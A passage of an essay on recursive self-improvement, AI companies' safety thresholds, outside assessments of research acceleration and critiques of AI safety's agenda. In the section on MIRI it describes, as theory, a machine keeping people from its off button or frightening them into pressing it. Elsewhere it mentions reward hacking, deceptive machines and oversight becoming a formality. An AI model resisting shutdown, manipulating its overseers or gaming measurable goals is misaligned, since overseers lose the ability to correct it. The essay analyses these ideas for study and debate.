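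The two sides also use different definitions. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for ability that becomes infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term whenever AI compresses years of progress into months. If automation made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, the feedback would have failed to sustain itself, as Naam expects, but people would still get a decade of progress every year.

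## Self-improvement in the laboratories' policies and reports

A company that promises to act before an intelligence explosion starts has to define one more precisely than a researcher needs to. Since 2023 the largest AI companies have published safety policies that list dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all list the ability to do AI research, alongside others such as helping to make biological weapons. These companies have turned Good's argument into a threshold, and by November 2026 people were arguing about whether Anthropic had already crossed its own.

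### Where the companies drew the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and, above it, Critical. A model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can do AI research without people. A sign of this would be either a model that is a superhuman research scientist or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

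OpenAI worries that new abilities would appear faster than its staff could find and fix the dangers. Yudkowsky had the same worry about an explosion lasting a weekend, but OpenAI's threshold allows for one lasting months.

Anthropic set a lower bar in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. "Dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold. AI progress must be running at twice its earlier speed, automation must be a plausible and substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Only the last condition retains part of Good's argument, since progress could double in speed once and then stay at the new rate.

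Double speed means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a year at double speed must also give an 81-fold gain. Doubling every researcher's productivity might achieve much less, because experiments would still have to wait for chips.

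Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also had one threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and another for AI that can do all the work of a team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost.

| Definition | What improves | Who directs the work | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Each machine's successor | The machine | No timetable |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | One program's own code | The program | An hour to a year |
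| OpenAI, Critical | The company's models | AI, though the speed test doesn't check | Five times the 2024 pace |
| Anthropic | AI abilities overall | AI alone, or people with its help | Twice the earlier pace |

Good and Yudkowsky described what the machine does. The companies made the idea measurable by setting thresholds for speed instead, and a company can meet either threshold with people still in charge of every project. A forecaster interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described the drawback of measurable thresholds, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself.

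Neither Good nor Yudkowsky appears in the four main sections of Anthropic's policy. In its notes on how it wrote its framework, OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy for one procedure and Meta's for some of the criteria. Following the citations would therefore lead from one company to another, and might never lead back to Good's 1965 paper. Older contacts still appear in acknowledgments, where Altman thanked Holden Karnofsky for reading drafts of his 2015 posts on machine intelligence, and Anthropic thanked Karnofsky in June 2026 for feedback on its main publication about self-improvement.

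### What happens at the threshold

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes three complaints about the Critical threshold. The first is that the threshold comes too late, because seven months at five times the normal pace would bring almost three years of progress. The second is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. In its report on the model GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked danger that no outsider had evaluated. The third is that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of progress or say how many months "several" is.

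The post proposes stopping development when AI can complete tasks that take a person two months. It would measure this using the time horizon, a metric from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. An outside body could check whether a model had reached the threshold, which is a clear improvement. But in spring 2026 METR was already running out of hard enough tasks, and could say only that one Anthropic model had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

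The post prefers Anthropic's factor of two to OpenAI's factor of five. Including the consequences makes the comparison less favourable to Anthropic, because OpenAI promises to halt and Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour more systematically, attempt ambitious security projects and publish a report for outside review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the company's commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap. Anthropic calls these goals public targets, not hard commitments. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't promise to follow them alone.

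The policy used to be stricter. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the changes that in March 2025 it separated two thresholds, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. If a model crossed the first, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, which no longer has a separate threshold for entry-level research.

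Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite was that if one company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Altman proposed a laboratory in 2015 for much the same reason. The reasoning may be right, but a threshold is of limited use if the company that reaches it believes it can't stop.

OpenAI's promise to halt may not last either. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for hacking (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

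### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, is the fullest account by any company of how much of its own development AI already does. They define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. They write that "We are not there yet" and don't regard it as inevitable.

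By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Their introduction measures the eightfold increase against 2021–2025 instead, but the two baselines can't give exactly the same multiple because output had already begun to rise in 2025.

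Even eight times as much good code would not make research eight times as fast. If writing code takes half of an engineer's week and becomes eight times faster, the whole job gets done only 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. METR similarly estimates, in the title of a note, that the eightfold figure plausibly means an uplift of more than two for researchers.

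The company also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would with no AI at all. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the claim literally. If it were true, Anthropic would be equally well off with its AI or with staff who had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times normal speed. Redwood considers that very unlikely. The staff may have been right about the tasks they had in mind, but those tasks make up only part of their jobs.

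Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison with people is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

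In another test, a group of Claude agents worked on an open research problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

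A model's ability to choose what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic searched records of its researchers working with Claude and found 129 moments where the researcher had gone down a wrong path. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November.

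These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, the overall figure would be about 42%, so the researcher would usually be the better guide. Nobody knows how common each kind is in real work. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than the 64% itself, because the selection was the same for both models.

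### METR's assessment

All these figures come from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

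They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on the company's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

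The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, it says, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own figures the better guide.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

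An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and a change of pace between two periods doesn't show that it will. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said, plausibly, that it was removing information that could help other developers. The redactions have a precedent in Sutskever's 2016 argument for sharing less as the goal gets closer.

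The estimate matters because Anthropic's threshold is also a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The unpublished version, which METR read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

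METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already.

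In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. So Anthropic has twice been more reassuring in public than its outside reviewer thought the evidence justified.

### What counts as the "self"

Other companies now pursue self-improvement openly. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes among the company's goals building an automated AI researcher and finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that month that the company's agents did three days of work for every day its researchers did. That appears to be more help than the High threshold requires, though a day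 of an agent's work may not equal a day of an engineer's. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called AI an "alien mind" and hoped for a slowdown.

Several start-ups have made self-improvement their whole business. Conitzer lists Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. The first two take their names from "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that Yudkowsky helped to spread. Recursive promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on its website.

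In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. Yudkowsky's seed AI was one program rewriting its own code, so the answer was clear. At Anthropic, copies of one model help produce a different model by writing code, which people review, and the work runs on chips made by other companies. Companies have been improving themselves for centuries, so "self-improvement" describes something new only if the self is the model, which does not yet do the job alone.

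Salvaggio objects to more than the word. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, but improving an AI system also requires deciding which problem matters and noticing when an approach has failed. No automatic check covers those judgments. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker. The agents in the loop all come from the same training, so they converge on the same ideas, and the loop amplifies noise.

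As evidence, Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The papers' authors then graded the agents' attempts. The agents could do the engineering, but they used feedback poorly and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's experiment, in which agents closed 97% of the gap, because those agents could see at once from a score whether an idea had helped, while the agents in the other test had to decide for themselves what would settle the question. Agents seem to do very well at research with such a score and badly at research without one. How much they can accelerate AI research therefore depends on how much of it can be set up to be scored this way.

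Nobody appears to have answered Salvaggio directly, but Favaro and Clark had already replied to a similar objection. They argue that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, people could spend all their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude. This is a good argument for a large speedup but a weaker one for an explosion. If choosing and judging make up a tenth of the work and the other nine tenths become instant, research becomes ten times as fast but then gets no faster unless AI learns to do the last tenth too.

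The thresholds measure the pace of progress, whoever or whatever causes it, so they don't depend on an answer to Salvaggio's question. But the question matters for control, because people who still choose the problems and judge the results have some chance of noticing that a new model has gone wrong. Conitzer worries that this oversight could become a formality, because people may approve steps they no longer understand when an AI assures them that the steps are safe. He compares them to judges deciding on bail, who may hesitate to overrule a computer that has labelled someone high-risk.

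Conitzer also found that people who discuss self-improvement have very different results in mind. Some imagine a much stronger version of today's AI, better at hacking and proving theorems. Others imagine AI that runs factories and sends out space probes. Still others imagine AI whose reasons people could no more understand than a dog could understand a choice between moving to Japan and Turkey. Better computer security might be enough preparation for a stronger version of today's AI, but it would do little about AI whose reasons people could not understand.

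### Reading or experience

It is unclear whether people at these companies expect an intelligence explosion because they have read about one or because of what they see at work. The best evidence available is an interview study by Field and colleagues, who invited 182 researchers in 2025. Twenty-five agreed to interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August and September. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

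Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

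The numbers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample was unlikely to include anyone who had never heard of the idea. One author alone created the categories for the answers, and Claude, made by one of the companies under discussion, sorted participants' positions for the charts.

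The participants' accounts of their workplaces are more useful. Every participant at a leading company said that self-improvement was regularly discussed there, and some said that their leaders encouraged these discussions. A PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One former company researcher attributed the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", after watching repeated predictions of failure turn out wrong. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies.

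A researcher at a leading company defended the word "singularity" because they couldn't see past the point where a machine improves itself so quickly, which they called an event horizon. Vinge used the word in the same sense, though the researcher may have picked it up from colleagues without reading him. The interviewers also asked whether participants had read "AI 2027", but the paper doesn't report how many had.

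Experience can explain only part of the belief. People at these companies had watched AI take over more and more of their programming, so they had good reason to expect it to speed up research. But in 2025 none of them had seen an AI system design a successor that then designed a better one. To believe that this would happen, they had to rely on an argument, whether from a book, a colleague or their own extrapolation.

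At a conference at Asilomar in 2017, a stranger sat down next to Conitzer and immediately asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. Conitzer found this absurdly forward. By 2026 he was writing about the subject himself, because AI could by then program, prove theorems and do research. He had known the idea for years, and the abilities of AI systems made him take it seriously. This is one academic's later recollection, but it fits the interviews better than the view that people simply absorbed a doctrine.

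### Warnings that may also sell

When a company announces that its product may soon design its own successor, it is also telling investors that its lead could grow by itself. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. Salvaggio notes that METR's assessment appeared shortly before the planned share sale, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment. METR says that it took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

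Conitzer doubts that any company would advertise how much damage its product could do, and thinks that many employees who give warnings are sincere. He mentions Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Giving up a job to say so is better evidence of sincerity than a company's essay, but it is evidence only of Coxon's own sincerity, and a company can profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe.

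The August report is the strongest evidence against simple hype. Anthropic told the public that the speedup was below two, but said in its private report that a figure above two was plausible. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have published the higher estimate. But Anthropic also had a reason to prefer the lower one, because two was the threshold in its own policy. It therefore had an incentive to report a large speedup when describing its products and a smaller one when assessing their risks.

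Anthropic's position on slowing down also commits it to little. Favaro and Clark write that more time would probably be good, and that they expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware thinks that is obviously not going to happen. Anthropic has promised to work on ways to verify a pause, and progress on that would be better evidence of its intentions than another warning.

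## Which risks the field studied and which it left aside

The safety policies that list self-improvement as a danger also list biological weapons and hacking, but hardly any list discrimination. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) names only two developers whose policies cover it, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere. Silva attributes the omission to the intellectual roots of AI safety. If Silva is right, the people who spread the intelligence explosion argument also determined which risks the field would study.

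This is true only if the argument favours some kinds of research over others and researchers chose those kinds because of it. There is good evidence that the argument favours some kinds, but much less about why researchers chose them.

### What the argument recommends

If a machine were to go from human ability to something far greater in a weekend, its makers would have to get its goals right in advance, as Yudkowsky argued. They couldn't experiment on a machine that didn't exist yet, so they would have to study idealized agents, which are mathematical models of a perfectly rational machine. They could also largely ignore competitors, customers and lawmakers, because the first machine would soon be too far ahead for anyone else to matter.

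If takeoff lasts thirty years, almost all of this advice changes. Researchers can study systems already in use, and they need to know how systems from many companies affect one another and who gains power from them.

Burden gives much the same summary of the argument people were making until 2014, which starts with a sudden jump in AI ability and ends with the need for careful design.

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, followed this advice closely. Besides its work on Löb's theorem, it studied whether a rational machine would let people switch it off. Burden describes a result on this question by Nate Soares and colleagues. To illustrate, suppose the machine has a safe plan worth 10 points to it. It will keep people away from the off button if shutdown is worth nothing, but will frighten them into pressing the button if shutdown is worth 20.

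The designers could set shutdown at exactly 10, so that the machine doesn't care either way. But then it has a reason to gamble. A reckless plan with a 10% chance of 100 points and a 90% chance of nothing is worth only 10 on average. If the machine can make people press the button whenever the gamble fails, the plan is worth

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 points,

which beats the safe plan.

The result applies to any machine that maximises a fixed score, however long it took to build. It is less useful to engineers working on language models, because the makers of these models never write down their goals as numbers. Burden also reports the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection to reasoning from what most possible machines would do. Nearly every combination of open and closed windows on an aeroplane has at least one window open, yet engineers build aeroplanes with all of them closed. Engineers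 who have time to test and correct their machines may likewise avoid most dangerous designs.

### What people funded and published

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot, set a different kind of agenda. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems:

- Negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal.
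- Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what people wanted.
- Scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people can't check in full.
- Safe exploration, or trying new actions without causing a disaster.
- Distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those in its training.

Roytburg and Miller connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and oversight with the supervision of a superintelligence. These connections are based on resemblance, though Dario Amodei's contacts at the time make them more believable. Roytburg and Miller suggest no such source for safe exploration or distributional shift, and a robot maker who had never heard of Good would have reasons to study both.

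Funding is better evidence of influence. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became a major funder of the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that the funder has put more than $205 million into groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) American government agencies have shown little interest in this research, so donors with ties to effective altruism dominate its funding. GiveWell's citation of Bostrom's book links the argument to Open Philanthropy's parent organisation, and grants link Open Philanthropy to researchers.

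But donors didn't fund only the work that the explosion argument recommends. *Transformer* describes a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside real neural networks. Dan Hendrycks called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, funders steered researchers towards existing models and away from idealized agents.

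Safety research has also grown rapidly. Silva examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences grew too, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 to 1,290. Most of the people who wrote those papers entered the field long after the mailing lists had become inactive.

### What the studies of the field measured

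Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how a small community became so influential. According to their abstract, the community produces and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read about the intelligence explosion on a forum, find a predicted date for it in a forecast, and then get career advice from people who believe the forecast.

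Transformer gives examples of how closed this world can be. To join the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI's goals, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field isn't enough. The AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at ordinary conferences. A typical answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

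This is good evidence of how ideas could pass from one cohort to the next. But Ahmed and colleagues described one community without comparing it with others, so their study can't show what the community's members would have worked on if they had never encountered the argument.

Roytburg and Miller measured how far AI safety has grown apart from AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

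Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people in the same group. Suppose a small network has five links between safety researchers, three between ethics researchers and two between the groups. Eight of the ten links join people in the same group, so homophily is 80%. If two groups of equal size formed links at random, it would be about 50%. Roytburg and Miller found 83.1%.

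That figure probably exaggerates the divide. The paper describes these collaborations as links between people who work exclusively on either safety or ethics. That can't be literally true, because co-authors share the keywords of their joint paper, so someone with only safety keywords can never have written with someone who has only ethics keywords. The calculation must use a looser label. Even then, writing a paper together makes two authors' scores more similar, which automatically raises homophily. Also, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had keywords from both lists.

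Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so this concentration has little to do with the division between the fields. Their test of distance gives more convincing evidence of a gap, though a modest one. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

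Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, report a starker division. They had a language model score 3,536 papers on how far each dealt with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Someone who has found a fault in a face-recognition program may have no reason to discuss superintelligence.

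Definitions matter even more when people measure how varied safety research is. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", followed references from eleven influential papers, and kept 383 papers. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails on blurred pictures. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, and included papers on self-modifying agents and extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk.

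A search for "robust" is bound to find papers about noise. The paper acknowledges that its search also left out the forums, which are where believers in an intelligence explosion write most.

Silva's study has the opposite bias. It used a language model to put each paper into exactly one class, and the model's instructions defined safety as work on "highly capable systems" and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. Papers on discrimination went into ethics by definition, so it isn't surprising that only 11% of safety papers mention direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The instructions also put the robustness of ordinary models under reliability, so Silva's study would not count a paper on blurred pictures as safety research, although the other study would place it in its largest group of safety research.

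*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes that AI safety include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the label because it affects whom governments invite to give advice. Under their definition, AI safety has studied bias for years, so the complaint that the field ignores bias becomes a complaint that one part of the field ignores another.

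None of these studies shows why researchers chose their subjects. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on measurements a computer can make automatically. Machine-learning conferences like such measurements, and that alone would lead researchers to study some risks more than others, regardless of what the field's founders had read. Companies may also prefer to fund research that doesn't threaten their products.

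The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange in 2022 may allow a better test, because it also ended a large fund for research on AI risk for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. If people who lost grants moved to other subjects while similar researchers with other funders did not, that would be fairly strong evidence that the money had shaped their choices.

### Five risks the field may have neglected

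If the intelligence explosion argument shaped the research agenda, we would expect researchers to have been slow to study risks that matter little in a fast explosion. Critics say that the field neglected several of these risks. But a risk can be missing from one community's work because nobody thought of it, because people knew of it and did nothing, or because others were already studying it.

Researchers in AI ethics studied present harms. They documented face-analysis programs that made more mistakes with some groups than others, and a health-care program that referred too few Black patients for extra help. Silva found 254 papers that focus on race, and 55% of them appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

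Fear of extinction clearly affected which risks some people chose to study. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't follow that work on extinction should always come first. A project that certainly protects thousands of people can be worth more than one that has almost no effect on the chance of extinction.

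Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that fears about the distant future divert money and attention from present harms. The claim about money is hard to show, because a donor who stopped funding work on AI extinction risk might pay for malaria nets or pandemic research rather than audits of hiring software. The claim about attention is stronger, because a parliament has limited time for AI. Loi and colleagues point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. This doesn't show that Heinrich would have chosen different priorities without the adviser.

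Concentration of power is different, because the explosion argument makes it more important. If one project will overtake the world, it matters enormously who owns it. OpenAI's founders worried about this, but treated it mainly as a reason to build AI themselves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list private concentration of power among the subjects safety researchers have often treated as marginal, and cite work on it by others. So people in the lineage knew about the risk but for a long time did little research on it.

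That has begun to change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists autocracies that rely on AI among the main challenges. Loi and colleagues complain that it ignores environmental damage, but the paper takes the explosion as its starting point and still covers much more than the machine's goals.

The gradual loss of human influence fits the prediction best. In 1863, Butler had imagined people slowly becoming dependent on machines, but a slow decline can't happen in a takeoff that lasts a weekend. Burden describes how Paul Christiano revived the idea. In his scenario, companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI systems that pursue measurable goals. A police system, for example, lowers the number of reported crimes instead of the number of crimes. The figures improve while the world gets worse, and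 people lose control without any single day marking the loss.

Loi and colleagues propose another slow route, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any large threat. They suspect that believers in existential risk overlook such routes because long causal chains are hard to model. They admit that nobody has yet tested this, and a long chain may deserve less weight, since every link can fail.

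Misuse is no longer neglected. Older versions of the argument gave it little space because a criminal has little use for a machine that nobody controls. Silva's definition of safety now includes misuse, and most companies' thresholds concern the use of AI to make weapons or attack computers. Researchers have mostly studied misuse that could kill many people at once. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, challenged this focus at a 2023 summit in Britain. If an abusive partner threatens a woman with fake explicit pictures, she asked, "is that not existential for her?" Harris used "existential" more loosely than Bostrom does, but police and courts need help with such cases too.

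The field considered interacting AI systems from the start, but mostly as something to avoid. In 1962 Good wanted a single machine because several might come into conflict. Christiano described a chain of failures in which a few automated systems go wrong after a shock and push others into conditions they weren't built for. Several of the peer-reviewed papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected are about safety and cooperation between learning agents. Technical researchers had therefore studied parts of the problem before 2024, without needing the idea of an intelligence explosion to justify the work.

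The timing gives some support to the claim that the argument shaped the agenda. Burden places the growth of work on misuse, slow loss of control and risks from several interacting systems after *Superintelligence*, when people began to question the idea of a sudden jump. *Concrete Problems* also came out in those years. But neural networks became useful in the same period, so researchers could see risks that had been hard to imagine in 2005. Criticism also influenced the agenda. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the technical focus of safety research sidelined effects on society, and the field then broadened in response to critics.

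### Gebru and Torres's charge

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement, argue that the lineage carries an ideology, which they consider a deeper problem than its narrow agenda. They call this ideology TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

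In *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a 2023 discussion, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the TESCREAL bundle and identifies singularitarianism mainly with the intelligence explosion. Torres says the acronym began as a convenience, because they kept having to list one movement after another when writing about someone like Bostrom.

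Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper in which they make the case. Its main steps are:

1. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and some of them developed transhumanism.
2. Later transhumanists hoped to improve people through technology, within a single generation.
3. Shared members, money and institutions connect transhumanism to the other six movements, and discriminatory attitudes survive in them, including a preoccupation with IQ.
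4. These movements present AGI as the way to paradise or to extinction, and their members are among those who fund and build it.
5. A system meant to do anything has no defined purpose, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe.
6. The race to build AGI therefore harms people now, while talk of extinction helps companies escape blame.

Bostrom's career shows that the personal connections are real. In 1962 Good had considered specially bred people as a fallback, which directly links breeding to the explosion. But none of the five steps of the intelligence explosion argument refers to breeding, IQ or the value of anybody's life.

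In an abstract reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres contrast AGI with systems built for specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by ordinary standards. This claim about testing deserves an answer regardless of how accurate their history is. Engineers can test a lift by loading it with more weight than it will ever carry, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a general system to do. In practice, companies test for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which is useful but leaves most uses untested.

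Brennan answers in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the seven movements don't form a single creed. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay would cost lives. They do share some assumptions, such as that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares this to two American parties that both believe in elections. Outsiders can use the label to notice shared assumptions, but not to work out what a particular person believes. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

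Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts, and writes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". People who believe AI might kill everybody within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change.

That depends on how likely the disaster is. About eight billion people are alive. If a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 of them on average, which many other projects can match. If a trillion future people count as well, it saves about a million lives, so whether to count them matters a great deal. If the project lowers the chance by one percentage point, it saves 80 million living people on average, and people can think it worthwhile without counting future generations.

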